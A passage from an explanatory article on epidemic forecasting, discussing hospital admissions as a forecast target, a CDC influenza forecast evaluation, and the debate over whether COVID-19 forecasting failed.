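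Hospital admissions are also easier to forecast because reported cases give an early signal of them. Lopez and colleagues point out that US death forecasts and French hospital admission forecasts, both of which generally used local case counts as an input, did better than US case forecasts.

CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers 39 models that forecast weekly influenza admissions in the United States from November 2025 to May 2026. Twelve of them, including the combined forecast that the agency uses in its public messages, consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. The combined forecast ranked seventh. In the COVID-19 case evaluation, only two models did at least as well as the baseline in every state. The two evaluations are only loosely comparable, because influenza forecasters have many past seasons to learn from.

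The combined forecast's 50% and 95% intervals did not capture the rise in late December or the fall in mid-January. Because this target depends much less on who gets tested, the similar failure supports the view that changes in case reporting were not the main reason the COVID-19 forecasts failed at turning points.

The share of infections that leads to a recorded hospital admission can change, just as ρ can. Vaccination, a milder variant or a shortage of beds can lower that share, and an analyst who misses the change will underestimate infections. Hospitals that test every patient also count some infected people who were admitted for other reasons.

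Admissions also come later than cases, and they are a poor measure of how far a disease has spread among people who rarely become seriously ill. At the start of an outbreak, there may be too few admissions to show a trend. If authorities stop collecting good case data because forecasters now predict admissions, those forecasts will lose one of their best inputs.

### Did COVID-19 forecasting fail?

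The best-known general criticism is *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), by Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner. *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance*, a study of ambulance services, quotes their list of causes, which starts with poor data and wrong assumptions and also includes a lack of transparency, groupthink and selective reporting.

In a published reply, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo objected to judging point forecasts. They argued that the size of an epidemic can vary so much that policy should depend on the risk of extreme outcomes, not on a single expected number. This is a good argument for acting early under uncertainty, but it does not help forecasters who published intervals, because most of those intervals did not express the uncertainty they were supposed to.

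*Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* responds to a similar accusation from Vikram Patel of Harvard, who blamed early models' death estimates for spreading panic. It argues that the largest estimates were worst cases that assumed no interventions, and that people can prevent a predicted disaster by changing their behaviour in response to the prediction. That defence is fair for scenario projections, but the Forecast Hub's teams were predicting the next four weeks, and their case forecasts often did worse than assuming no change.

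The errors also went in both directions, so the criticism is misleading if it means that experts habitually exaggerated. In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts how large the epidemic would be by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 30,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, but the official count reached 75,346. Across four questions, only 36 to 57% of the experts gave a 75% interval that contained the outcome, compared with 8 to 20% of members of the public.

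The US case forecasts failed at turning points, but it is too broad to say that forecasting as a whole failed. Most teams' forecasts of US deaths beat the baseline, and the ensemble beat it for cases as well. Poor data, which critics list first, was a major cause of failure in March 2020. For the later forecasts, removing the weeks with revised or abnormal counts made almost no difference, so cleaner case counts alone would probably not have prevented the worst errors.
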